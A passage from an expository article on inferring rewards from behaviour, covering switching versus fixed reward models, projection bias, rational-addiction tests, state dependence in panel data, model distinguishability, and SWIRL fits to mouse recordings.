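The part in brackets is the value of the next state if the mode stays the same, minus its average value over the modes that might follow. It exactly cancels the anticipation of mode changes that the planner would otherwise show. If modes never change, it is 0 and the fixed reward is $r_z$.

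Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 2, which requires neither softmax choice nor modes. For any rule $U(\xi)$ that scores a whole trajectory $\xi$, including all the changes in the person's preferences, there is an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward whose optimal policies are exactly those that are optimal under $U$. The proof makes the entire history part of the state. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when the agent receives $U(\xi)$ for the completed trajectory.

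The number of possible states grows very fast. After ten junctions with three ways to go at each, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, different histories, and no history can occur twice in the same trajectory. The reward for one history therefore need not constrain the reward for another. If $U$ is 1 for the path a mouse took and 0 for all others, the mouse behaved optimally, whichever path it took.

So the claim that one reward fits an agent's behavior is empty unless the analyst limits the state or the reward. For example, the analyst could require $z$ to rise and fall as thirst does, or let the reward depend on only a few features. Switching models need limits for the same reason.

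### A shopper who may be hungry later

A model can fit perfectly and still misdescribe what the agent wants. For example, a shopper who has just eaten can buy food at a price of 1. With probability $p$, the shopper will be hungry in the next period and the food will be worth 5. Otherwise, the food will spoil and be worth nothing. Not buying is worth 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the softmax temperature is 1.

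For a shopper who plans over the augmented state, buying is worth

$$-1 + 0.9\times p\times 5$$

At $p=0.5$ this comes to 1.25, so the shopper buys with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.25})$, or 0.78. A shopper who plans as if satiety will last forever counts only the price, so buying is worth −1 and the probability of buying is 0.27.

Suppose the shopper is a planner, but an analyst fits a switching model that leaves out anticipation. When sated, the shopper buys food 78 percent of the time. The log odds, $\log(0.78/0.22)$, are about 1.25, so the analyst concludes that buying food has a reward of 1.25 in the sated mode. This model fits the sated shopper's choices exactly as well as the true one, but it wrongly implies that the shopper enjoys buying food when full.

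Then a friend invites the shopper to dinner, and $p$ falls to 0.1. Buying is now worth $-1+0.45=-0.55$ to the planner.

| Model | Buys at $p=0.5$ | Buys at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, food worth 5 when hungry | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Non-planner with the true rewards | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Non-planner, refitted with a reward of 1.25 for buying | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Planner with the log-policy reward from $p=0.5$ | 0.78 | 0.78 |

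The refitted model mispredicts the second situation because it represents a fact about the future as part of the shopper's tastes. The log-policy reward leads to the same error, even though it is a fixed reward for an agent that plans. A fixed reward predicts the change only if it is a reward for what the shopper values, which is eating the food when hungry.

An analyst could make the switching model fit by adding another mode, "sated and invited to dinner", in which buying has a reward of −0.55. But each new value of $p$ would need its own reward, whereas the planner uses the same number, 5, for every value.

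### How well people foresee their own tastes

The example assumed that the shopper either foresees hunger perfectly or ignores it. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people are usually somewhere in between. They understand in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how much. Suppose a person's tastes depend on a state $s$, such as hunger, and the true utility of consuming $c$ is $u(c,s)$. Someone who is now in state $s'$ predicts that in state $s$ it will be

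$$\tilde u(c,s\,|\,s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s')$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the prediction is correct, and if $\alpha$ is 1, the person expects to keep today's tastes forever. When a mode replaces the state, $\alpha=0$ gives the planner in the augmented model and $\alpha=1$ gives the agent in the usual switching model.

Their clearest evidence on hunger comes from a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones included crisps and chocolate bars. The experimenters asked either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, and set the delivery for one of the same two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

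| | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be sated at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Sated when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers' choices depended both on how hungry they were when choosing and on how hungry they would be later. The two rows would be the same if the workers had foreseen their tastes perfectly, and the two columns would be the same if they had not looked ahead at all. We can estimate $\alpha$ by assuming softmax choice and treating the 78 and 26 percent as true tastes, since those workers were choosing for the state they were already in. On these assumptions, the sated workers foresaw about 56 percent of the difference that hunger would make, which puts $\alpha$ at 0.44. The hungry workers foresaw about 69 percent of the difference that satiety would make, which puts it at 0.31.

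These figures are rough, and they can be read another way. A hungry worker might have understood the effects of hunger perfectly but expected to be hungrier than usual at the same time next week. Loewenstein and colleagues say it would make little difference to their model whether people mispredict their state or its effect on their tastes. In either case, people plan for only part of the change.

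An experiment with coffee mugs gave similar numbers. People given a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The researchers then paid both groups for guessing the other side's price accurately. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, so each group foresaw a little over half of the gap. A related study tested predictions about oneself rather than others, and people who imagined owning a mug predicted a lower selling price than they asked for once they had it.

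The pattern also appears over longer periods. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later, with and without a transplant. Those who received a kidney had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who did not had a higher one. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute this mainly to people underestimating how far they will adapt. They mention noise as a possible exception, since people seem to expect to get used to it but find it more and more irritating.

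Projection bias can also hide a change in tastes from an observer. Suppose a person has 18 units to spend over three periods, with no interest or discounting, and gets used to whatever they consume. Utility in each period is the logarithm of consumption minus an accustomed level, which starts at 0 and moves halfway toward actual consumption after each period. Someone who foresees this will consume 3, then 5.5, then 9.5. Someone with $\alpha=1$, who fails to foresee it, will consume 6 each time. So will someone who never gets used to anything, so an observer cannot tell these last two people apart from their choices alone.

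If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the person will also tend to depart from the plan. Loewenstein and colleagues prove, for three periods and under standard assumptions about utility, that a person who is building up a habit will consume more in the second period than they planned in the first. The person's tastes have changed more than they expected, even though nothing unexpected has happened in the world. An observer who knew the plan might say that the goal changed.

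### Rational addiction, cigarettes and milk

Economists have studied the same question with data on smoking. The theory of rational addiction, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, combines a fixed utility function with full anticipation, or $\alpha=0$. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, give a version with yearly steps. Utility $U(c,q,A)$ depends on smoking $c$, other goods $q$ and a stock of past smoking $A$, which builds up and wears off:

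$$A_t = c_{t-1} + (1-\delta)A_{t-1}$$

A larger stock raises the value of one more cigarette, which economists call reinforcement. For a harmful good, a larger stock also makes the smoker worse off overall. The smoker knows both facts and takes them into account when deciding how much to smoke.

A myopic smoker could have the same utility function and the same stock but ignore how today's smoking will change that stock. Economists tell the two apart by looking at how smokers react to future prices. Suppose the government announces a large tax increase for next year. A smoker who plans ahead has a reason to cut down now, because a smaller stock will make it easier to smoke less when cigarettes become expensive. A myopic smoker has no reason to react until the price goes up.

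The traditional test uses a condition that the planner's smoking must satisfy. If utility is quadratic and the stock lasts one year ($\delta=1$), then

$$c_t = a_0 + a_1 c_{t-1} + a_2 p_t + a_3 c_{t+1}$$

where $p_t$ is the price. A positive $a_1$ indicates reinforcement, and a positive $a_3$ indicates that the smoker looks ahead. Since this year's smoking also affects next year's, economists use past and future prices to isolate the part of $c_{t+1}$ that prices explain. Becker, Grossman and Murphy applied this test to American cigarette sales in 1994 and concluded that smokers do look ahead.

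Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the same test to Canadian data on other goods. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared to be more addictive than cigarettes. They then simulated consumers who never look ahead and whose consumption changes slowly, and the test often found rational addiction in the simulated data too.

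Slow changes in consumption can mislead the test because this year's level will usually be close to both last year's and next year's. Suppose 90 percent of any deviation from the average carries over to the next year. The best prediction of this year's level from its two neighbors then gives each a weight of $0.9/(1+0.9^2)$, or about 0.50, even though nobody is planning ahead. Using prices to isolate the effect of $c_{t+1}$ should prevent this, but Auld and Grootendorst found that the false result is still likely if consumption is very persistent or if even a small part of the variation in prices is a response to demand.

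Dragone and Raggi propose a different test. Infinitely many consumption paths satisfy the traditional equation, and all but one eventually explode. They solve for the stable path, in which this year's consumption depends on last year's consumption and on current and future prices, but no longer on next year's consumption. In simulations of consumers who do not look ahead, this version correctly found no effect of future prices. They then applied it to the Canadian data. The table shows the estimated effects on this year's consumption, with standard errors in parentheses.

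| Good | Last year's consumption | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | 0.136 (0.120) |

Consumption of all four goods is persistent, but next year's price has a statistically significant effect only for cigarettes. Dragone and Raggi count an effect in either direction as evidence of looking ahead, since people who expect a price increase may either cut down or stock up. Stocking up requires foreseeing only the price, but cutting down in advance, as the Canadian smokers seem to have done, makes more sense for someone who also foresees their own craving.

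This is reasonable evidence that smokers anticipate something, though the contrast with milk is weaker than it looks. The estimate for milk is twice as large as that for cigarettes, and it fails the test only because it is imprecise. The data are yearly national totals that begin in the 1960s. Cigarette taxes might also rise when people are already turning against smoking, in which case next year's price would partly reflect this year's attitudes.

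Even a perfect test of this kind would rule out only $\alpha=1$. A smoker who foresees half of the future craving would also react to next year's price, though less strongly. Dragone and Raggi note that smokers with self-control problems, who plan ahead but give too much weight to the present, would produce the same pattern in the data as Becker and Murphy's fully consistent smokers.

### When anticipation is partial

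If people foresee half to two thirds of a change in their tastes, both standard models are wrong about them. A sated shopper with $\alpha=0.5$ predicts that food will be worth 2.5 when hunger comes, although it will be worth 5. At $p=0.5$, buying is worth $-1+0.9\times0.5\times2.5=0.125$, and the shopper buys with probability 0.53.

An analyst who assumes one fixed reward and full planning will infer that food is worth 2.5 to this shopper when hungry. Varying $p$ will not expose the error. At $p=0.1$, the analyst correctly predicts a probability of 0.32, because the shopper uses the same 2.5. The error shows up when the shopper is actually hungry and acts as if food is worth 5. The analyst then has two values for the same food in the same state, and might wrongly conclude that the reward has switched.

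An analyst who uses a switching model without anticipation infers that buying has a reward of 0.125 in the sated mode, although the true reward is −1. The model then predicts that the sated shopper buys with probability 0.53 for every value of $p$. It can still fit the hungry shopper's choices, because the hungry mode has its own reward function.

Either analyst could solve the problem by estimating $\alpha$ along with the rewards. Their models would then be the same, including the rewards for each mode, the switching probabilities and the degree of anticipation. If they set $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 in advance, any error in it will distort the rewards they infer.

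This may also matter for the labyrinth mice. Ke and colleagues inferred that even in explore mode, a mouse gets a reward of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, for reaching the water port from elsewhere. The port may be just another place to explore, since this mode gives high rewards to much of the maze. But a mouse that expected to be thirsty soon would also have a reason to go there, and a model that plans for one mode at a time can represent that reason only as a reward for being at the port.

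## What data can and cannot separate the accounts

More recordings of the same kind would not show whether the mice in explore mode visit the port out of curiosity or because they expect to be thirsty. No data can distinguish a switching reward from a fixed reward when the two are the same model under different names. But the right data can settle factual disagreements between the accounts, such as whether the agent's own choices change the hidden variable and whether the agent plans for that change.

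### True and spurious state dependence

Economists met this problem in employment records. A woman who worked last year is much more likely to work this year than one who did not. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. In the first, which he calls true state dependence, working changes a woman's skills, tastes or costs, so that she would choose differently now if she had stayed at home. In the second, which he calls spurious state dependence, women differ in some lasting, unrecorded way that affects whether they work, and last year's work is only evidence of that difference.

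The two explanations have different policy implications. A short jobs program can reduce unemployment for years if a spell of unemployment makes later unemployment more likely, but its benefit ends with the program if some people are just more prone to unemployment. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) makes the same point and cites an estimate that unrecorded differences account for 90 percent of the variance in young men's lifetime utility from their careers.

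Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from an urn, and a red ball means that the event happens. If all the urns have the same contents and everyone puts the ball back, past draws don't help predict the next one. If the urns contain different mixtures, someone who has drawn many red balls probably has a redder urn, so past draws help even though they don't change the urn. If the urns start out the same but each red draw adds more red balls, past draws help because they have changed the urn. In another scheme, someone replaces a random part of each urn's contents after every draw, whatever color was drawn. Past draws then help too, but old ones help less than recent ones.

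The urn that gains red balls works like Stigler and Becker's stock of musical skill, while the urn with random replacements works like a mode that switches on its own. However, Heckman's distinction does not match the dispute about rewards, because both accounts can involve true state dependence. When a mouse drinks, it becomes less thirsty, so its own action changes the hidden variable. When a mode switches only at the port, the mouse also changes the hidden variable by going there.

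Heckman applied these ideas to married American women aged 45 to 59, about 80 percent of whom worked either in every year of a three-year period or in none. When he ignored hidden differences, the estimated effect of recent work on current work was 1.46. In his most general model it was 0.136. The hidden differences also changed over time, with a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years, as one would expect from the urn with random replacements. When he required them to drift in this way, the estimated effect of recent work almost doubled. The estimate of true state dependence therefore varies with the assumptions about the hidden variable.

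### Two populations with the same pairs of choices

Suppose people choose between A and B at every step. In a mixed population, half the people choose A with probability 0.9 every time, and the other half with probability 0.1. In a habit population, everyone starts with A or B at random and then repeats their last choice with probability 0.82.

A person in the mixed population chooses A twice in a row with probability $\tfrac12(0.9^2+0.1^2)=0.41$, and a person in the habit population does so with probability $0.5\times0.82=0.41$. All the other pairs match as well, so an observer who sees only two choices per person cannot tell the populations apart, however many people there are. A third choice separates them:

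| | Mixed population | Habit population |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, then A | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Probability of B, then A | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Chance that A comes next after A, A | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Chance that A comes next after B, A | 0.50 | 0.82 |

In the mixed population, someone who has chosen B and then A is equally likely to belong to either half, so the chance of another A is 0.5. In the habit population, that chance depends only on the last choice.

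In the mixed population, the order of choices does not affect a sequence's probability: AAB, ABA and BAA each have a probability of 0.045. In the habit population, ABA has a probability of 0.016, while AAB and BAA each have 0.074. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026) describes the general test. If people have stable choice probabilities and each choice is an independent draw, shuffling the periods in which they faced the same circumstances should not change how often each sequence occurs.

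They also show how to use two choices per person to calculate the share of the variation in choices that comes from lasting differences between people. In the mixed population this share is 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.64 in the habit population, where there are no lasting differences, because it assumes that past choices have no effect. De Paula and Tamer warn about this error.

Lasting differences in taste between households can account for most of what looks like habit. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, studied 47,933 soft drink purchases by 8,100 American households, who bought the same kind of drink as last time in 59 percent of cases. In a model without lasting hidden tastes, having bought cola last time multiplies the odds of buying it again by 4.6. This factor fell to 1.15 when Dano and colleagues allowed each household its own taste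 for each kind of drink, while the estimated effect of price hardly changed. Their method works for any distribution of tastes across households, but it assumes that each household's tastes stay the same throughout.

### A mode that changes within one person

Heckman's remedy for differences between people is to run the test within one person's history. This works for the mixed population, because each person's share of A will settle near either 0.9 or 0.1. It works less well if the person changes.

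Suppose that everyone has two modes, choosing A with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, and switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step. Past choices have no effect on later ones, but people still repeat their last choice about 76 percent of the time. After someone chooses B and then A, the chance that they choose A again is 0.60. With the same repeat rate, that chance would be 0.50 if people belonged to two fixed types and 0.76 if they had only a habit. An observer might therefore infer a combination of lasting differences and a weak habit, although these people have neither. De Paula and Tamer note that a failed shuffling test does not show whether the cause is an effect of past choices, shocks that persist or people who change type.

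Longer sequences can help separate the accounts. If a person has fixed tastes and a habit that depends only on the last choice, the probability of a sequence depends on its first choice and on how many times it contains each step from one choice to the next, but not on the order of the steps. BBABA and BABBA start with the same choice and contain the same steps, so they should be equally common in any mixture of such people. With the changing modes, their probabilities are 0.0088 and 0.0069. This difference is so small that an observer using only this comparison would need more than 18,000 sequences before it reached two standard errors.

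Suppose, as an extreme case, people always choose A in one mode and B in the other, and switch modes with probability 0.18. Every sequence of choices, of any length, then has exactly the same probability as in the habit population, so only an intervention can separate the two. Suppose someone has just chosen A, and an experimenter makes A unavailable for one step, so the person has to take B. Someone with the habit will choose B again with probability 0.82. Someone with the modes was probably still in A mode while taking B, and will choose B next with probability 0.30.

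Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, define the effect of a past choice through a similar thought experiment, which randomly assigns half of a group of firms to be active in a market and the other half to be inactive, then compares how many in each half are active one period later. They prove that an analyst can calculate this average effect without running the experiment, from records of as few as four periods, if the firms' hidden differences are permanent and their choices follow a softmax rule. For the habit population, the calculation correctly gives $0.82-0.18=0.64$. It also gives 0.64 for people who always choose A in one mode and B in the other, because their records are the same as the habit population's, but the experiment would find no effect for them.

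### What can be learned about agents who look ahead

Hidden tastes are harder to account for when agents look ahead, because these tastes then also affect how much agents value the future. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2019), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, deal with this by comparing sequences in which the effects of hidden tastes cancel out.

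Suppose that an agent chooses between options 0 and 1 by a softmax rule. The log odds of choosing 1 are $a_i$ if the last choice was 0 and $a_i+\beta$ if it was 1. Here $a_i$ is person $i$'s lasting inclination toward option 1, and $\beta$ is the true effect of the last choice. Consider the sequences 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1. Writing $P(1|0)$ for the probability of choosing 1 after 0, and leaving out the first choice, which is the same in both, we get

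$$\frac{P(0|0)\,P(1|0)\,P(1|1)}{P(1|0)\,P(0|1)\,P(1|0)} = \frac{P(0|0)}{P(1|0)}\cdot\frac{P(1|1)}{P(0|1)} = e^{-a_i}\,e^{a_i+\beta} = e^{\beta}$$

The inclination $a_i$ cancels out of the ratio because the two sequences have the same first choice, the same last choice and the same number of 1s, so the ratio is the same for everyone. Together these three facts are a *sufficient statistic* for the hidden taste, meaning that among sequences that share them, the taste doesn't affect which one occurs. The ratio is 1 in the mixed population, so $\beta$ is 0, and about 21 in the habit population, so $\beta$ is 3.03.

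If only the last choice matters, the future value of an option depends on what the agent chooses now, but not on what it chose before. The future value is then part of $a_i$ and cancels too. Aguirregabiria and colleagues can therefore recover $\beta$ whether or not people look ahead, even if they discount the future differently. But with hidden tastes unrestricted, the choices cannot be used to tell a planner from a non-planner in this case.

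The analyst can recover less when the effect of a choice depends on how long the agent has been making it. For example, a worker who looks ahead values a first year in a job partly because it leads to a second year with more experience. The value of that second year depends on the worker's hidden taste and does not cancel. If workers do not look ahead and the record covers $T$ choices, the analyst can recover the effect of every length of experience up to $T-2$, but if they do look ahead, the analyst can recover none of these effects with this method without a further assumption.

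Aguirregabiria and colleagues assume that extra experience stops mattering after some number of periods, $d^*$. Another period then adds nothing to future value, so the troublesome term disappears. If the record has at least $2d^*+1$ choices, the analyst can find $d^*$ and the effect of the last period of experience that matters. For example, if experience matters for three years, the analyst needs at least seven choices and still can't find the effects of the first and second years.

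The method also assumes that tastes are permanent, that shocks are drawn independently at every step, and that outside conditions such as prices are the same in the periods compared. Dano and colleagues drop the last assumption, but they require that past choices do not affect later conditions. Thirst violates this requirement even if the observer measures it, because drinking makes the mouse less thirsty on its next visit. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity in Dynamic Panel* (2025) extends the approach to some cases with this kind of feedback.

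A changing mode can still look like an effect of past choices. If people switch with probability 0.1 between choosing A nine times in ten and choosing it one time in ten, the ratio is about 2.9. The analyst would conclude that $\beta$ is 1.06, although past choices have no effect. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that the sequences 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 should give the same ratio, which provides a check on the model. Here the two modes are mirror images of each other, so the sequences do give the same ratio and the check would not reveal the mistake.

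### When more data never help

An observer may also never see the sequences that would separate two models. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) ask when this happens for two models of an environment with a finite memory. As in a reward machine, past events determine the current memory state, but here that state affects what the agent observes next.

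Suppose that an agent collects data by following some behavior policy. For a history $h$ of actions and observations, let $L_M(h)$ be the probability that model $M$ gives to the observations, given the actions. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(M|h)}{P(M'|h)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(M')}\cdot\frac{L_M(h)}{L_{M'}(h)}$$

If the two models agree on every history that the policy can produce, the last ratio is always 1, so the odds between the models never change from their prior value. An analyst with only a single run could not distinguish this from slow learning.

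Murjani and Patel give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery. Two models differ on whether delays on the route persist into that period. The planner's records can never test this, because the planner sends nothing on the route then, which is the only time the models' predictions differ. A single shipment just after a late delivery would test it.

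A policy can visit every memory state and still not produce data that separates the accounts. Murjani and Patel show this with a small maze, called a T-maze, in which the agent can wait or run. In the cue model, the environment stores whether the first observation was "left" or "right", and running reveals the same side again. In the blind model, there is no memory, and running shows left or right at random. Waiting shows left or right at random in both models. An agent that always waits puts the cue model into each of its two cue-tracking memory states half the time but learns nothing about which model is true. If the agent instead waited once, saw "left" and then ran, seeing "right" would rule out the cue model, and seeing "left" would double its odds.

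To find such cases, Murjani and Patel run the two models side by side. Their algorithm starts from the initial pair of memory states and explores every pair that the policy can reach. At each pair, it compares the models' predictions for every action the policy might take. If the predictions never differ, no amount of data from this policy can separate the models. If they differ somewhere, the algorithm returns the pair of states and the action. When the analyst includes actions outside the original policy, this result identifies the missing experiment. In the T-maze, that experiment is to run after seeing the cue.

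The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of state pairs, actions and observations, and does not depend on the length of the histories. The algorithm agreed with a brute-force search on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tested, and it took less than five seconds for about a million state pairs. This version of the check works only if the same actions are possible after every history.

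An earlier method by Cipollone and colleagues learns such models from fixed records. Its guarantee assumes that the policy produces data that can distinguish memory states. Murjani and Patel found that this assumption failed in three of their four test environments. In the fourth, it held only trivially, because the policy reached just one memory state at each step, and the records still could not separate the two candidate models. Adding the experiment the algorithm identified made the two candidate models distinguishable in all four environments and made the assumption hold in the three where it had failed.

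Choosing an experiment one action at a time can miss the informative one. In all four environments, no first action gave any information, and a method that always chose the most informative next step reliably found the informative experiment in only two. In one environment, the agent has to pull two different levers in order, and neither pull is informative alone. Random exploration is enough when the required sequence is short, but when it takes eight steps with two possible actions at each, random exploration succeeds only about once in 256 attempts.

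Murjani and Patel's results are about environments, but the argument seems to carry over to an observer who studies an agent, though their paper does not show this. The situations the observer arranges would be the actions, and the agent's choices would be the observations. The part about the odds should apply to any two accounts of the agent that give the same probabilities, including policy-equivalent reward machines and the accounts of the shopper whose chance of being hungry later never varies. The algorithm is more limited because it requires recorded events to determine the memory state, which they do for a reward machine but not for a mode that switches at random.

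If the inference is right, an observer who only watches a mouse in an unchanged maze is in the same position as the agent that always waits. The observer may also need to combine interventions. For example, testing whether a mouse remembers finding the port dry requires letting it find a dry port and then returning it to the junction while it is thirsty.

### Experiments that separate the accounts

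The most direct experiment is to set the hidden variable. Suppose an experimenter gives a thirsty mouse water in its cage just before it enters the maze. If its choices depend on thirst, it should be less likely to run to the port. If it has a water mode that ends only at the port, or a reward machine that changes nodes only after a visit, the drink should make no difference. This experiment cannot separate a reward that depends on thirst from a mode that switches when thirst changes, but behavior after the intervention can help. Richman and colleagues' hungry mice did not go back to food as soon as the stimulation of their thirst neurons ended. If their reward had followed the activity of those neurons from moment to moment, they would have gone back at once, unless changing plans is itself penalized.

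A second approach is to change how the hidden variable evolves. If each drop of water is twice as large, a mouse that visits the port because of thirst should wait longer between visits, while a mouse that leaves home mode with a fixed probability per step should come back as often as before. To test for anticipation, the experimenter could play a tone that means the port will soon close for several hours. Only a mouse that plans for its future thirst should respond by going to drink when it is not yet thirsty. However, a mouse that ignores the tone may just not have learned what it means.

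An experimenter can also bring the mouse to the same junction, equally thirsty, after different histories, in which it either found the port dry or did not visit it. If place and thirst are the whole state, the mouse should turn toward the port equally often in both cases. If it does not, its choice depends on something else from the past, which could be a belief about the port, a habit or a history-dependent reward. The experimenter has to choose the route, for instance by closing doors. If the mouse chose its own route, a hidden mode could have caused both the route and the later turn, and the dependence on history would be spurious.

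De Paula and Tamer show that if people choose differently when they face the same state again, they are not following a fixed rule that always gives the same action in that state. This test works even without different histories. But no finite record can rule out that the whole sequence of choices was fixed in advance.

Finally, the observer can measure the hidden variable or ask about it. The observer could weigh a mouse before and after each trip to estimate roughly how much water it needs, then compare that estimate with the mouse's choices. People can say how likely they are to choose each option. De Paula and Tamer cite surveys about occupations, work after a pregnancy and purchases in which people often gave probabilities strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

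Such answers could quickly separate the populations in the earlier examples. In the mixed population, each person would say that their chance of choosing A is 90 or 10 percent and would give the same answer every time. In the habit population, people would say 82 or 18 percent, depending on what they chose last. People whose modes switch with probability 0.1 would also say 90 or 10 percent, but their answers would change with their mode and would not always match their last choice. This works only if people know their own probabilities and report them accurately, which de Paula and Tamer suggest checking against a short record of actual choices.

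## What comparisons of fitted models have found

Researchers who compare switching and fixed rewards in animals usually use existing recordings. They fit several models to part of the data and compare the models' log-likelihoods on the rest. Models with several rewards have usually scored higher. How much this counts against a fixed reward depends on which fixed-reward models the researchers included.

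### Switching crossed with history

The model of Ke and colleagues, which they call SWIRL (for "switching IRL"), has two optional features. The next mode can depend on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on the previous place as well as the current one. They fitted all four combinations:

| Model | The next mode depends on | The reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| I-1 | current mode | current place |
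| I-2 | current mode | current and previous place |
| S-1 | current mode and place | current place |
| S-2 | current mode and place | current and previous place |

I-1 stands in for the multi-intention inverse Q-learning of Zhu and colleagues, and S-1 for the model that Nguyen and colleagues fitted to taxi data. All four variants estimate rewards in the same way, so differences between their scores should reflect their assumptions about memory. Ke and colleagues also fitted a fifth model, with a single reward that depends only on the current state and action.

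To score held-out behavior, SWIRL averages the predictions of the modes:

$$P(a_t\,|\,\text{past}) = \sum_z w_t(z)\,\pi_z(a_t|s_t)$$

The weight $w_t(z)$ is the probability of mode $z$ given everything the animal did before action $a_t$. After each action, the algorithm raises the weights of the modes that made the action likely, then applies the switching probabilities.

Ke and colleagues first tested the models in a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid. In home mode, the agent got a reward for being at home. In water mode, it got one reward for arriving at the water and another for leaving it. It tended to switch modes after reaching either place. They generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps and fitted the models to 80 percent of them. Only S-2 recovered the reward functions accurately, and only S-1 and S-2 reliably identified the agent's mode at each step. All four variants predicted the remaining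 trajectories better than the single-reward model did. S-2 still performed reasonably well when they scrambled up to 30 percent of the states and actions in the training data.

Ke and colleagues designed this agent to match the assumptions of S-2. The test therefore shows that their method can find this structure where it exists and that leaving out either kind of memory distorts the rewards, but it provides no evidence about mice.

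The second test used recordings of the thirsty labyrinth mice, cut into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. Zhu and colleagues had used 200 similar trips of about 20 steps, less than 4 percent as much behavior. With three modes, S-2 inferred a water map, a home map and an explore map, and both optional features improved the held-out score. In S-2's inferred sequence of modes, visits to the port consistently came near the end of a stretch of water mode. The other variants inferred some stretches of water mode with no port visit, and many rapid switches between modes.

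History affected the reward mainly in explore mode. In water mode, the reward for reaching the port was high wherever the mouse came from. In explore mode, a mouse already at the port got 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ke and colleagues connect this to the port's 90-second time-out. If the state included the port's timer, a fixed reward for drinking would also give the mouse a reason to leave.

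SWIRL predicted the mice's behavior better still with windows of three places and of four, the longest Ke and colleagues tried. The inferred modes hardly changed. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse may not know the whole maze and so relies on where it has just been. But four places is also about how much history Rosenberg and colleagues needed to predict a mouse's turns, and mice with plenty of water had nearly the same turning habits as thirsty mice. SWIRL derives the policy from the reward, so it can represent a turning habit only as a reward for certain sequences of places. The better predictions with longer windows are therefore good evidence that the mice's behavior depends on where they have been, but not that their reward does.

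### When a longer memory predicts worse

The third test used mice wandering in an empty arena without food or water. Software had divided their movements into "syllables" such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most common syllables and merged immediate repeats, which gave 159 trajectories of 300 syllables. The current syllable was the state and the next one was the action. They chose five modes because the fit stopped improving beyond five. This time the variants with history had lower held-out scores, and S-1 was the best model.

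Ke and colleagues give two explanations for this result. One is that their preprocessing merged and dropped syllables, so the time between consecutive entries can vary a lot. The other is that the behavior has "only Markovian dependency", which they conclude by treating SWIRL as a way to test hypotheses.

If the first explanation is right and the preprocessing hid the effects of history, a low score for the models with history cannot show that the mice's behavior lacks those effects, which is the second explanation. The second explanation is also too broad. The modes in S-1 persist, so earlier syllables help to predict the next one even in the winning model. At most, the result suggests that history has little effect on the reward within a mode.

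A correct model can score worse than a simpler one if there is too little data. S-2 includes S-1 as a special case, so with perfect fitting it would match the training data at least as well, but it has more parameters to estimate. Suppose a mouse turns left 52 percent of the time after one history and 48 percent after another, and the two are equally common. A model that ignores history predicts 50 percent, which lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.0008 per turn compared with the true probabilities. A model with history has one more probability to estimate, and if it learns from $n$ turns, the extra estimation error lowers its log-likelihood by about $1/(2n)$ per turn. With fewer than 625 turns, the model with history will on average predict new turns worse, even though it is correct. In the arena data, the longer window raised the number of situations in each mode from 9 to as many as 81.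 The safest conclusion is that one more syllable of history did not help to predict these processed sequences.

All four variants also beat two standard autoregressive hidden Markov models, which have hidden modes but no rewards. Ke and colleagues take this as a sign that learning rewards helps to explain behavior. However, they also show that when each action is a choice of the next state, as it is here, a SWIRL mode without history reduces to a mode of the standard model. The standard models could therefore have made the same predictions as I-1 and S-1. The advantage of those two variants must come from how the researchers estimated the models, perhaps because planning for a reward rules out some erratic policies.

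The arena recordings include dopamine levels in part of the brain, which provide a check on the inferred rewards that is independent of behavior. In two of the five modes, the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine, at 0.40 and 0.48. This modestly supports the idea that the rewards are more than a summary of habits, but it does not favor switching rewards over a fixed reward. The modes that rewarded pausing became more common late in the recordings, as the mice slowed down, but a fixed reward that depends on tiredness could produce the same trend.

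### A recurrent network that assigns the modes

The latest of these models is PRISM, which Sheng and colleagues published in May 2026. It replaces switching probabilities with a recurrent neural network that updates a summary of the trajectory at every step and outputs a weight for each mode. Each mode's reward depends only on the current state and action, so memory affects only the weights.

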